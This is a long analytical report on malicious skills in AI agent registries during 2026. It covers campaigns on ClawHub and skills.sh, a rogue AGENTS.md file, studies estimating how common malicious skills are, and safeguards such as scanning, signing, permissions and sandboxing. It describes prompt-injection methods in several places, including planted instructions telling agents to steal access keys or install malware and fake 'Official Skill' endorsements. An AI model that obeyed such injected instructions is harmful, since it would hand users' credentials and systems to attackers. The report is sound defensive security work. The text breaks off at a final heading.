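The skills looked professional and offered things that many people search for. About a third were cryptocurrency tools. Others summarised YouTube videos or followed share prices, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's. According to the documentation, users had to install another program before the skill would work. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, the program was a trojan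 that recorded keystrokes.

Of the other six skills, three came with a fake login tool, two hid a back door in code that otherwise looked functional, and one posed as a weather tool while it sent the agent's access keys to an outside server.

Several other companies found the same campaign. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious skills and reported that the first 28 appeared between 27 and 29 January. Trend Micro found hundreds on ClawHub and others on SkillsMP. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a skill named "clawhub" that had 7,743 downloads when a researcher identified it on 2 February. ClawHub removed the skill the next day, but a renamed copy appeared that same day. Koi, Snyk and OpenSourceMalware all traced skills to the same server, which is good evidence of a single operation. None of them established how many people installed the malware.

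The campaign depended on users trusting skill authors to be honest, and ClawHub did almost nothing to check whether they were. The Hacker News says that after reports of the campaign, Steinberger added a button for flagging skills, and ClawHub began to hide any skill with more than three flags.

Many of these attacks relied very little on the agent. Koi describes instructions that a person had to carry out by hand, and in the version Trend Micro describes, the user saw a dialogue box requesting a password. Limiting the agent's permissions does little to protect users who install the malware themselves.

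By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double the earlier number, and ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen to about 7.7%, though this figure is approximate because the 824 probably include skills that ClawHub had already removed. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

### Five later skills on ClawHub

The February reports led ClawHub to screen new skills automatically. In June, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May.

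Two of the skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for stock and currency traders and used the ClawHavoc method to steal data from Macs. The malware and the server were new, so another group may have copied the method. A third skill delivered the original Atomic Stealer in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. The software company JFrog had reported this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

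The last two skills were designed to make money from the agent's advice and actions. One, money-radar, recommended banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server and instructed the agent to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any.

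All five skills relied on the assumption that authors are honest. Reviewing money-radar's text also could not show what it would recommend, because its publisher could change the recommendations after installation without editing the skill. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

It is less clear how serious the last two cases are. Many ordinary websites earn commissions on the products they recommend, and the main complaint against money-radar is that users would mistake its links for neutral advice. Unit 42 calls letssendit a pump-and-dump scheme but does not report how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost.

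### The skills.sh campaign and its 1.7 million installs

In August, researchers at Zenity Labs reported the skills.sh campaign, in which attackers copied existing skills and made them harmful only after their install counts had risen. According to TechRadar, the added text told agents to collect access keys for cloud services, databases and code repositories and send them to the attackers. The campaign showed that users can't rely on popularity as a sign of quality, or assume that an agent will run the same text someone reviewed.

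One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity said the figure was an aggregate and that it could not tell how many people the attack had harmed, although TechRadar called the installs downloads in its headline and wrote of more victims than ever. One computer can account for several installs on skills.sh. Many of these installs must also date from before the skills became harmful, and some of those users may never have received the new text.

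The count of 1.7 million installs may be false. All the listings on skills.sh together had about 6.2 million installs in early February, so 1.7 million is surprisingly high for copies of other people's skills. Another security firm had already shown that outsiders could inflate the site's counts, and these attackers had an obvious reason to do so.

Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks. Almost a third of the dangerous skills used Claude Code or OpenClaw to install malware.

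### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

In October the company Forever Security reported finding a harmful AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The case involved no registry and no installation. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file that looked like ordinary engineering notes but told agents to install a malicious software package and hand over session tokens, which let an outsider use an account without its password.

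Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did serious damage. Its researchers then reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code. They could not find out how the file had reached the computer, but they assume a website placed it there, since browsers can save some kinds of file without the user's confirmation.

The failed assumption was that an instruction file in the working folder comes from someone the user trusts. That is usually true in a software project, but a Downloads folder is full of files from strangers. Forever Security advises people never to start an agent there.

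Two of the report's claims go too far. Agents do not follow everything in an AGENTS.md file, since even the simple attacks in Skill-Inject failed much of the time. There are also changes the companies behind the agents could make, although the report says they have nothing to patch. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from the Downloads folder, or ask the user first, just as some harnesses ask whether to trust a new project.

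### Cases from November

On 26 November, AIR (the firm behind the June demonstration with a changed web page) counted 487 public repositories containing the same family of Windows malware. The campaign, which AIR calls TrojanPony, had been running since July. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the attackers copied well-known skills and plugins for coding assistants, added words such as "improved" to their names and left most of the functions working. The copies also installed a program that steals passwords.

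The 487 repositories include hundreds of copied skills, along with infected AI apps and a fake version of the game GTA 6. Twenty belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so a user who checked the developer's identity would have found a real person with a real history. One infected skill was still in a public directory during the investigation and had passed three automated security checks.

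Earlier that month the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that posed as utilities. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) lists trojans, password stealers and programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The article does not say when Acronis found the skills or how many it checked. These skills may overlap with Koi's 824, so adding the two counts could count some skills twice.

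### What most harmful skills do

Most known harmful skills spread ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds that 607 of them (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake requirement first, as in ClawHavoc. The paper concludes that the sample reflects a few large campaigns and contains almost no examples of many possible kinds of attack.

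A sample from other registries shows more variety. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com:

| Main method | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch and run outside code, usually to steal passwords or keys | 110 | 70.1% |
| Override the agent's instructions or safety rules | 16 | 10.2% |
| Both | 8 | 5.1% |
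| Neither | 23 | 14.6% |

Of these 157 skills, 115 did something a reader could not have inferred from their public descriptions. One described as a calculator gave an outsider control of the computer, and an email skill secretly copied every message to an attacker. Most of the harmful content was in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% was in scripts, so a scanner that reads only code would miss nearly all of it.

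*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 131 confirmed malicious skills and found that 82 hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story. Thirty-four of them were malicious installers, and the other main goal was to steal passwords and keys. A few recorded the user's conversations or registered the agent with an attacker's server.

The figures probably understate attacks that work only by persuading the agent. Researchers can recognise known malware or a connection to a criminal server, but a sentence that steers the agent towards a bad decision may look like clumsy advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study by Ox Security, which checked 542,207 software components of various kinds between July and October. Of the agent skills it flagged, 44% contained instructions to send data out and 26% contained prompt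 injection or related attacks. None ran code when installed, because installing a skill usually just copies a folder.

### Who reports the attacks

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi used its report to introduce a free skill that checks other skills. Palo Alto Networks now lists a Koi product among its own, so Unit 42's references to Koi's findings are not independent confirmation.

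The attacks are still real, since competing companies found the same malware and the registries deleted the skills. Commercial interest matters more for the claims about scale. Snyk (2026), for example, announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" in the headline of a study of 3,984 skills. That figure counts every skill with a security flaw of any severity (36.8% of the sample), including careless handling of access keys. Snyk's researchers had confirmed 76 malicious skills.

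*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk's technical report, explains that the count of 76 malicious skills is too low because the team had no time to review every skill its software had flagged. However, the team counted copies of the same malicious skill separately if they had different names or authors, which raised the count.

Many university researchers have a different interest, because they are presenting a new detector and need to show that existing methods fall short. Most of the studies below at least describe their methods in enough detail for readers to tell what a percentage means.

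### Why the measured rates differ

Studies have used different methods to identify unsafe skills. In a December 2025 study, Liu and colleagues searched skills for 14 patterns that could make them unsafe. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, looked for critical flaws. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a stricter method, running suspicious skills and observing their behavior. Hu and colleagues collected the verdicts of ClawHub's own scanners. *Context Matters* (2026), by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, examined whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of their surrounding projects. For *MalSkills* (2026), people reviewed every skill that a new detector had flagged.

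| Study | Sample | Date | What counts | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns | Text search and a language model | 26.1%, or 5.2% with high severity |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills on the same two registries | January 2026 | Intentional harm seen when the skill runs | Text search, test runs, two reviewers | 0.16% |
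| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, mostly on ClawHub | Published February 2026 | A critical flaw | Scanner, with some manual checks | 13.4%, or 1.9% confirmed malicious |
| Hu and colleagues | 26,502 skills on ClawHub | Up to 18 March 2026 | A suspicious or malicious label | ClawHub's scanner results | Over 30% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and repository, none from ClawHub | March 2026 | A repository that looks suspicious | A language model compares the skill with its project | 0.52% of flagged pairs |
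| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills in seven registries | Published March 2026 | Malice confirmed by a person | New detector, then manual review | 0.27% |

The studies in the first two rows are the most useful to compare. Their teams share several members and took skills from the same two registries about a month apart. One study reports that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable, and the other reports that 0.16% are malicious. The registries could not have changed that much in a month, so nearly all of the 160-fold difference comes from the studies' different definitions and methods.

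### Malice, carelessness and capability

A scanner can flag a skill because its author meant harm or was careless, or because the skill does something powerful for a good reason. Liu and colleagues count all three as vulnerabilities.

Malice is the hardest to prove, although it is the easiest to define. The fake calculator is a clear case because an honest author would have no reason to make a calculator that gives a stranger control of the computer. Carelessness includes fetching the latest version of a software package instead of specifying one. This was the most common flaw in a sample of 1,218 skills that Liu and colleagues studied closely. Carelessness also includes leaving working passwords or access keys in a published skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 of these in 238,180 skills, fewer than one might expect.

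The researchers also found 121 skills, one with 2,032 downloads, that pointed to abandoned repositories whose addresses an attacker could have claimed. They registered the account names to keep attackers out. No attack had occurred, and the skills' authors may only have renamed their accounts.

Many flagged skills are powerful but legitimate. A program that tests a company's defences has to look for weaknesses, and a password manager has to read passwords. Liu and colleagues' method flagged 67.4% of security skills, and without that category the overall rate would fall from 26.1% to 24.8%. Hu and colleagues found that many of the 15 ClawHub accounts with the most flagged skills belonged to companies with no apparent wish to harm anyone. These accounts had many flagged skills largely because they published many skills.

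Running a skill reduces doubt about whether it is harmful but doesn't remove it. Liu, Chen and colleagues selected 4,287 skills by searching for suspicious text. They ran each in an isolated environment with fake passwords and watched for signs of theft or hidden activity. They found such signs in 762 skills, and 157 remained after two people reviewed them. Most of the other 605 were ordinary tools with a reason to do what they did.

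The team argues that the 157 skills were deliberately harmful because they contained an average of four harmful features each. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one publisher made 54.1% of them from templates, and every copy repeats its template's features. The registries removed all 157, which supports the result a little more, although a registry loses little by deleting a skill that researchers have reported.

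A high-severity rating in the earlier study does not prove malice either, because the study's software assigned severity by pattern, without judging the individual skill. Liu and colleagues write that the patterns behind the 5.2% figure strongly suggest malicious intent. But one of the high-severity patterns concerns access keys stored in the computer's settings, where many legitimate programs keep the keys they need.

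### Correcting the 26.1% for detection errors

Liu and colleagues tested their software on 200 skills that two people had labelled by hand. It flagged 60 skills, 52 of them correctly, and missed 11 of the 63 that the people had labelled vulnerable. These counts give its precision (the share of flagged skills that really are vulnerable) and its recall (the share of vulnerable skills that it flags):

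```text
precision = 52 / 60 = 86.7%
recall    = 52 / 63 = 82.5%

corrected rate = flagged rate × precision / recall
               = 0.261 × 0.867 / 0.825
               = 27.4%
```

Multiplying by the precision removes the false alarms and leaves 22.6% of all skills. Dividing by the recall then adds the vulnerable skills that the software missed. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the rate barely changes.

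The correction is valid only if the 200 skills are representative of the rest. Half came from each registry, but skills.rest supplied 64.4% of the full sample. When Liu and colleagues weight the test to allow for this, precision is 84.5%, recall is 83.8% and the corrected rate is 26.3%. They estimate that the rate is between 23% and 30%.

No version of this calculation changes what counts as a positive. The people who labelled the 200 skills used the same 14 patterns as the software, so both counted skills by careless authors as positives. The corrected figure estimates how many skills match at least one pattern, not how many authors meant harm. The published precision and recall apply to vulnerabilities in general, so they cannot be used to correct the 5.2% either.

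### Flagged skills and their repositories

Registries' own scanners labelled 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory as suspicious or malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many of these were false alarms, raised because the scanners judged each skill without its context. For example, a skill that modifies servers looks suspicious on its own but makes sense in a project for managing servers.

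To test this, they took skills that two detection programs had both rated as serious risks, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository. They dropped skills from ClawHub, which have no linked repository, and drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs from those that qualified, of which they could examine 2,887. A language model read parts of each skill and its repository and judged whether the two fitted together and whether the repository looked harmful.

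Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 0.52% of skills that "remain suspicious", which a reader could mistake for a share of all 238,180 skills. At the same rate, the full set of 8,153 flagged pairs would include about 42 suspicious ones. If each pair is a different skill, that is around 0.02% of the roughly 221,000 skills outside ClawHub.

This figure is too low to use as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. An attacker can copy a respectable project and add one harmful skill, as in TrojanPony, and the rest of the project will make the skill look more trustworthy. AIR's test skill was in a genuine repository with thousands of stars. The model also received only part of each project: up to 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README, and up to 100 lines from each of at most three other files.

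A manual check offers only modest support. Two researchers examined 18 repositories from the flagged set and considered all of them harmless. With so few cases, the true share of malicious ones could still be as high as about 15%:

```text
chance of finding none in 18, if 15.3% are malicious:
(1 - 0.153)^18 = 0.05
```

The study is good evidence that most serious-looking alarms are false. It cannot show that all but one in 200 of them are.

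### How removed skills and duplicates bias the rates

A crawl includes only the skills that still exist when it runs. Harmful skills tend to disappear sooner than others, so a crawl made after a clean-up will find few of them, even if many people had installed them. Liu and colleagues left out 7,353 listings whose repositories no longer existed, which they acknowledge could make their high-severity rate too low.

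Most of the missing repositories probably had nothing to do with malware. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listed skills that were no longer at their addresses, often because developers had rearranged their projects. But a small share of malicious ones would matter a great deal when the measured rate is so low:

```text
suppose 1% of the missing listings were malicious:  7,353 × 1% = 74
as a share of the whole crawl:                      74 / 42,447 = 0.17%
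```

Those 74 skills alone would be about the same share as the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in the same two registries.

Crawl timing may also explain why two counts from early 2026 found such different rates of malicious skills on ClawHub. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, or 1.9%. Koi found a rate of 11.9% in a set with 301 more skills. If the *ClawdPwned* crawl took place a few days before Koi's, most of those 301 could have been ClawHavoc uploads. If it took place a few days after, ClawHub could already have removed them. Either would account for most of the difference between the two counts. The abstract of *ClawdPwned* gives no date for the crawl, so this is only a possible explanation.

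Part of the gap could also come from different standards for what counts as malicious. *ClawdPwned* lists a shopping skill as malicious because it collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. An agent that buys things for its owner needs some way to pay, so another reviewer might call the skill badly designed rather than malicious. Unit 42 cites an even higher figure for the same weeks, from a report by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious.

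Duplicates can raise or lower the measured rate of malicious skills. Attackers often upload one skill many times under different names, which inflates the malicious count. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, about 85 came from one publisher. Counting those 85 as one skill would lower the rate from 0.16% to 0.07%. Their total of 98,380 skills was reached by adding the two registries' listings, so a skill listed in both is counted twice, which can lower the rate.

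Removing exact copies from a collection can raise the measured rate of malicious files. Suppose a collection has 100,000 files, of which half are exact copies of harmless skills and 160 are malicious files that each differ by a word or two. The malicious rate is 0.16%. Removing the exact copies leaves the same 160 malicious files among 50,000, so the rate doubles to 0.32%.

Every copy of a malicious skill matters to a user who picks from a list, because each is another chance to choose badly. Counting campaigns is the better way to learn how many groups are attacking a registry. Koi's first report on ClawHub allows both counts, since its 341 malicious skills fall into four groups, the largest with 335.

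### How many skills are deliberately malicious

The best estimates come from studies in which people confirmed that the skills were malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe their rate of 0.16% as a lower bound. To see what they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that had looked suspicious but that the full test had not confirmed as malicious. Of these, 1.9% were attacks that only work over several sessions. If that share holds for all 4,130, about 78 more skills were malicious, and the rate rises to 0.24%.

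The same check leaves a larger uncertainty about dormant triggers, which are code or instructions that did not activate during the 60-second test. The team writes that 93.2% of the 413 contained them, and it is unclear how many of these would ever do harm. If all of them would, about 4% of the skills in the two registries were malicious. That is hard to believe, since most of the unconfirmed skills that did show activity during the tests were legitimate tools. But if even a small fraction of the dormant ones were harmful, the estimate would rise noticeably.

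*MalSkills* reports a similar rate using a different method. Its detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and people confirmed 400 of them as harmful, or 0.27% of the total. This count excludes any harmful skills the detector missed. ESET reported a rate of about one in 300, or 0.33%, for the first half of the year. That figure depends on the company's own classification, but its sample of nearly 900,000 skills is by far the largest.

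A defensible estimate is therefore that 0.2% to 1% of skills in large public collections were deliberately malicious in the first half of 2026. The lower end is close to the rate people confirmed by hand. The upper end allows for detectors that found only about one in four malicious skills, and it matches ESET's count from March, when it had scanned far fewer skills. The higher rates in the table mostly measure carelessness, powerful functions or false alarms.

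The rates for ClawHub in early February fall outside this range. Estimates for those weeks run from Snyk's 1.9%, which covers only what it had time to confirm, to Koi's 11.9% and Bitdefender's 17%. An average over a whole year hides such bursts. Someone choosing a cryptocurrency tool from ClawHub at that time had a much higher than 1% chance of picking a fake, since Koi counted 111 of them.

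## What scanning, permissions and isolation can check

Several safeguards can replace the assumptions described earlier with checks. The table lists them roughly in the order in which a skill meets them.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What users no longer have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Before publication or installation | The author was honest and careful |
| Automated scanning | At publication and after updates | The skill contains no problem that software can recognise |
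| Signed and pinned versions | At installation and before each use | The text that someone reviewed is the text that runs |
| Declared permissions | When the skill loads | The skill stays within its stated purpose |
| Approval prompts | Before a tool call | Approval at installation covers this action |
| Isolation | While the agent works | The harness gives the skill no more access than it needs |
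| Company allowlist | Before the agent can load the skill | Employees can tell a good skill from a popular one |
| Removal | After someone finds a problem | Existing users will hear about it and act |

### Human review

A reviewer reads the skill's instructions, scripts and linked pages and compares them with its stated purpose. Unlike a scanner, the reviewer can also ask the author why a calendar skill needs a password or who owns a server.

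Reading everything on ClawHub would take a lot of work, but not an impossible amount. Xiong and Zhang found 65,175 listings in June. Allowing 15 minutes for each, about three times as long as it takes to read a median SKILL.md file, gives:

```text
65,175 × 15 minutes             = about 16,300 hours
16,300 hours / 1,800 per year   = about 9 person-years
```

ClawHub would then need about ten full-time reviewers to keep up with new skills at the early-summer rate of 206 listings a day, and would have needed about 43 at March's rate of 850 a day. Checking updates would require more reviewers, and getting a second opinion on every skill would double the number. A large company could afford the staff, but ClawHub is a free service run by an open-source project. Li, Wu and colleagues report that none of the major marketplaces requires a security review before publication.

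Reviewers can also approve a harmful skill because its files contain nothing suspicious. The maintainers of a GitHub repository accepted AIR's skill, which pointed to a web page that the firm later changed.

### Automated scanning

ClawHub relies mainly on software. In March, according to Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, the registry scanned skills after publication for known malware, passwords left in the files and obvious prompt injection. By June its listings carried results from three scanners:

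- A static analyser searches text and code for risky patterns without running anything.
- VirusTotal collects results from many companies' antivirus programs.
- An LLM scanner has a large language model read the skill and judge it.

Guo and colleagues argue that ClawHub's scanning in March could not establish whether a skill's description matched its code, or what might happen when an agent combined several skills. They built a system to check both and tried it on 2,500 ClawHub skills. More than 90% of the popular ones failed. A high failure rate is unsurprising, because a skill fails if any first-stage check returns a "block" verdict. But warning users about so many popular skills does little to help them choose between them.

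### How well ClawHub's scanners work

Xiong and Zhang audited the three scanners. Each had a usable result for more than 97% of listings, and 61,990 listings had a result from all three. The three results differed for 23,702 of these, or 38%.

| Result | Listings |
|---|---|
| No scanner flagged the skill | 37,842 |
| One or two scanners flagged it | 23,702 |
| All three flagged it | 446 |

The LLM scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. The LLM scanner flagged 15,874 skills that no other scanner flagged.

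To find out which scanner was right more often, the researchers needed human judgements of the exact files the registry had scanned. They therefore limited the pool to the 276 skills whose current version matched an archive from March, file by file. They sampled 180 of these: 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had.

Two people, one with five years' experience and the other with seven, judged the 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the ones they disagreed on. They flagged 69 skills and cleared 111. Xiong and Zhang weighted these judgements so that the results describe the whole pool. The brackets show 95% intervals, rounded to whole points.

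| Measure | LLM scanner | Static analysis | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67.40% (56 to 78) | 74.84% (57 to 92) | 50.74% (39 to 63) |
| Sensitivity | 61.06% (53 to 70) | 21.67% (17 to 27) | 25.11% (19 to 31) |
| Specificity | 81.28% (76 to 87) | 95.38% (92 to 99) | 84.54% (81 to 88) |

Suppose that a collection contains 100 skills that reviewers would flag. For a collection with the same mix as the pool, the published rates imply about 158 others that reviewers would clear. The scanners would then give these results:

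| Scanner | Flagged, out of the 100 | Missed, out of the 100 | False alarms, out of the 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 61 | 39 | 30 |
| Static analysis | 22 | 78 | 7 |
| VirusTotal | 25 | 75 | 24 |
| At least one of the three | 65 | 35 | 49 |

Sensitivity, which the previous section called recall, is the share of the 100 that a scanner flags. Specificity is the share of the 158 that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of its flags with which the reviewers would agree:

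```text
LLM scanner:  sensitivity = 61 / 100          = 61%
              specificity = (158 - 30) / 158  = 81%
              precision   = 61 / (61 + 30)    = 67%
```

The audit also found that reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged, and the last row of the table follows from this result. Adding static analysis and VirusTotal to the LLM scanner catches only about four more skills per hundred, but also raises about 19 more false alarms.

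A registry could still use the scanners to choose which skills people review. Reviewing only the 24,148 skills with at least one flag would take about 6,000 hours instead of 16,300. But if the audit's figures hold for the whole registry, about a third of the skills that need attention would go unreviewed.

That is uncertain because the pool is small and differs from the registry. It contains only skills that existed in March and had not changed by June. VirusTotal flagged about 19% of the pool but about 8% of the registry, so it may perform quite differently on other skills.

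Precision also depends on how common problems are. Reviewers would have flagged about 39% of the pool. If only 5% of skills needed review and the LLM scanner's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

The reviewers flagged skills that raised a definite concern that a person should look into, for example about privacy or money, whether or not the skill was malicious. VirusTotal is designed to recognise malware, and a skill that handles payments carelessly may contain none. Its sensitivity of 25% therefore does not show that it misses three quarters of all malware. The audit does show that a clean result from ClawHub's scanners cannot replace a review.

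### Blocking skills before publication

A registry could refuse suspicious skills instead of labelling them. Badhe and Tiwari tested this with their collection of 327 harmless skills and six kinds of attack. Fixed rules checked signatures, file fingerprints, version numbers, permissions and risky code patterns. A language model then compared each skill's instructions with its description and permissions.

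| Check | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20.0% |

The two checks work well together because they catch different attacks. Rules can detect the three of the six attacks that involved a missing signature, an altered file or an old version, but the other three depended on what the text meant.

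Rejecting one harmless skill in five would place a heavy burden on skill authors. If one skill in 300 is malicious, as ESET's count suggests, the combined check would reject about 65 harmless skills for every malicious one it stopped. The researchers created the attacks themselves, so real attackers who study the checks might get through more often. Other researchers have shown that attackers can evade scanning at installation.

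Software can also remove false endorsements and other misleading text from skill descriptions before a model chooses a skill. When the team added endorsements such as "Official Skill" to malicious skills, the model chose those skills in 45.64% of cases. Removing the misleading text reduced this to 8.72%. The paper names two Gemini models for this test, so it is unclear which one produced the figures.

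### Signed and pinned versions

A harness can check before each use that the files are the same ones someone reviewed. It computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files, and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. Tying approval to one version in this way is called pinning. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the files. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

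The Agent Skills specification requires neither, but registries can add signatures without waiting for it to change. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a curated registry that already scans and signs its skills.

Signatures make it harder to impersonate a known author, but a dishonest author can sign a harmful skill. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the harness has to check that nobody has replaced a newer version with it.

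The main drawback of pinning is that every update needs a new approval, including updates that fix mistakes. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when an edit might change the skill's behaviour by more than a set amount. This would mean fewer requests, but software would have to detect which edits matter, and changing a single web address can make a harmless skill harmful.

Pinning the folder would not have caught AIR's changed web page or a new version of an outside package. Skill authors can easily avoid unexpected package changes by naming exact versions. They could also copy a web page's text into the skill's references folder, although the agent would then miss later corrections to the page.

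### Permissions that a skill declares

If each skill declared what it needs, the harness could block everything else without judging the author's intentions. If the meeting-notes skill declared that it doesn't need the network and the harness enforced this, its scripts couldn't send the notes anywhere, even if someone later changed the instructions.

The specification's "allowed-tools" field looks like such a declaration. Its example allows a skill to read files and use two command-line programs, git and jq, without asking first. But harnesses treat it differently:

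| Product | What it does with "allowed-tools" |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Applies the field when authorising tool calls |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Does not read it |
| Vibe Code, a coding agent from the French company Mistral | Reads it but does not enforce it |

Mistral's documentation warns that the field "doesn't restrict anything" and advises users to limit the agent's own tools and permissions instead. This is sound advice for any harness, because those limits don't depend on what the skill's author wrote.

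Treating the field as a strict limit would still leave gaps. Git can upload files to a server, for example, so permission to use git includes some network access. Li, Wu and colleagues propose that skills declare the files they read and the network addresses they contact, and that users approve each kind of access separately, as they do with Android apps. They also want a set of tests to show which harnesses enforce the declarations.

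Authors would have to write more under this system, and some could not list in advance everything their skills need to access. For example, a research skill may need to visit whichever sites turn up in a search. A dishonest author could also request more access than the skill needs, and the user would have to notice.

### Approval prompts

A permission prompt lets the user judge an action just before it happens, when its purpose may be clearer than it was at installation. But prompts take time and attention. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a day, each call triggers a prompt, and the user spends ten seconds on each one, the prompts take about 33 minutes. Many people would stop reading them well before the end of the day.

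Using fewer, broader permission prompts saves time, but each approval authorises more. Li, Wu and colleagues point to early versions of Android, in which users faced so many requests that they approved them without reading. They consider the right balance for agents an unsolved problem. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw 2.0 offers one compromise, with one-time approvals that expire if an automated task starts to behave differently.

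A permission prompt also gives no protection if it appears after the commands have run. In February 2026 the security company Check Point reported a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's settings run commands before the user saw a prompt about trusting the project. Anthropic has since fixed it. The flaw was in one harness, so others that read the same skills did not necessarily have it.

Logs are a weak substitute for permission prompts. When the security firm Mitiga Labs tested a malicious skill on skills.sh, the skill copied a project's entire code to an outside server after four interactions with the user, and the audit log was empty. Even a complete log would not prevent the theft, and someone reading it would need to know which files the skill was supposed to open to recognize that anything was wrong.

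### Isolation from files and the network

Isolation can limit the damage even if the author is dishonest, the scanner finds nothing and the model follows every harmful instruction. The harness runs the agent's commands in a sandbox that contains only selected files and allows only selected network connections. In late 2026 the default depends on the product:

| Product | Default |
|---|---|
| Claude API | Skills run in a sandbox without network access |
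| Claude Code | Skills run with the user's own access to files and the network, and isolation is optional |
| OpenClaw 2.0 | The sandbox is off |

When OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August, a reviewer for the technology news site The Register argued that the release made the program easier to install but not secure by default. The reviewer also noted that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys unencrypted on disk.

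Version 2.0 improved security in other ways. TechSpot reports that it can confine file access to the agent's workspace and keep passwords out of the text the model receives. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) adds that the installer stops if the setup would expose OpenClaw to a network without a login. But OpenClaw's developers say the new controls for sharing a session are not a security boundary. Organisations that want stricter limits can use a rival harness such as NanoClaw, which runs agents in containers.

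Isolation is off by default in some products partly because it prevents useful work. A skill that edits documents across a large project, for example, needs access to all of them. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest matching the sandbox to the permissions each skill declares, but this works only if harnesses enforce those declarations.

A sandbox also can't protect the data that the task requires. An agent that summarises a confidential report must read it, and if the agent has network access, a harmful skill could send the report out. Badhe and Tiwari tested a monitor that follows sensitive data across tool calls and blocks forbidden transfers. It cut the success rate of their attacks from 100% to 23%. But it tracked the data correctly only about two thirds of the time, so it works better as an addition to a sandbox than as a replacement.

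An easier measure is to make the agent's standing instruction files read-only unless the user approves a change. This would stop a skill from leaving instructions in AGENTS.md that outlast the skill. People whose agents joined Moltbook would also have been asked to approve a change, since joining involved adding a recurring task to HEARTBEAT.md. Li, Wu and colleagues expect the rule to affect few legitimate skills.

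### Company allowlists and official restrictions

A company can avoid reviewing a whole registry by permitting only the skills its staff need. Reviewing forty skills at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. Li, Wu and colleagues recommend that companies treat skills like any other outside software by keeping an inventory, reviewing each skill before installation, watching for changes and planning what to do if one turns out to be harmful.

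Harnesses already provide some of the tools for this. In Vibe Code, an administrator can list the permitted skills in a setting called "enabled_skills", and the harness ignores the rest. It loads skills from a project folder only if the user has marked the folder as trusted.

The Vibe Code setting identifies skills by name, and an entry such as "test-*" permits every skill whose name begins with "test-". Relying on names is a weakness because nearly half the listings on skills.sh share a name with another listing. A stricter allowlist would record the fingerprint of each approved version as well as its name. Someone would then have to review updates, and employees who needed a new skill would have to wait.

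Some authorities have restricted the harness itself. In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to stop state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers. The reported reasons included leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and high energy use. Meanwhile, several local governments in China were offering support to companies building products around OpenClaw.

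Keeping OpenClaw off office computers is easier than judging thousands of skills, and it protects those computers from the program's mistakes as well as from malicious skill authors. But it also rules out harmless uses, and the same skills can run in other harnesses. No public evidence shows how well the offices have complied or whether incidents have fallen.

### Removal after discovery

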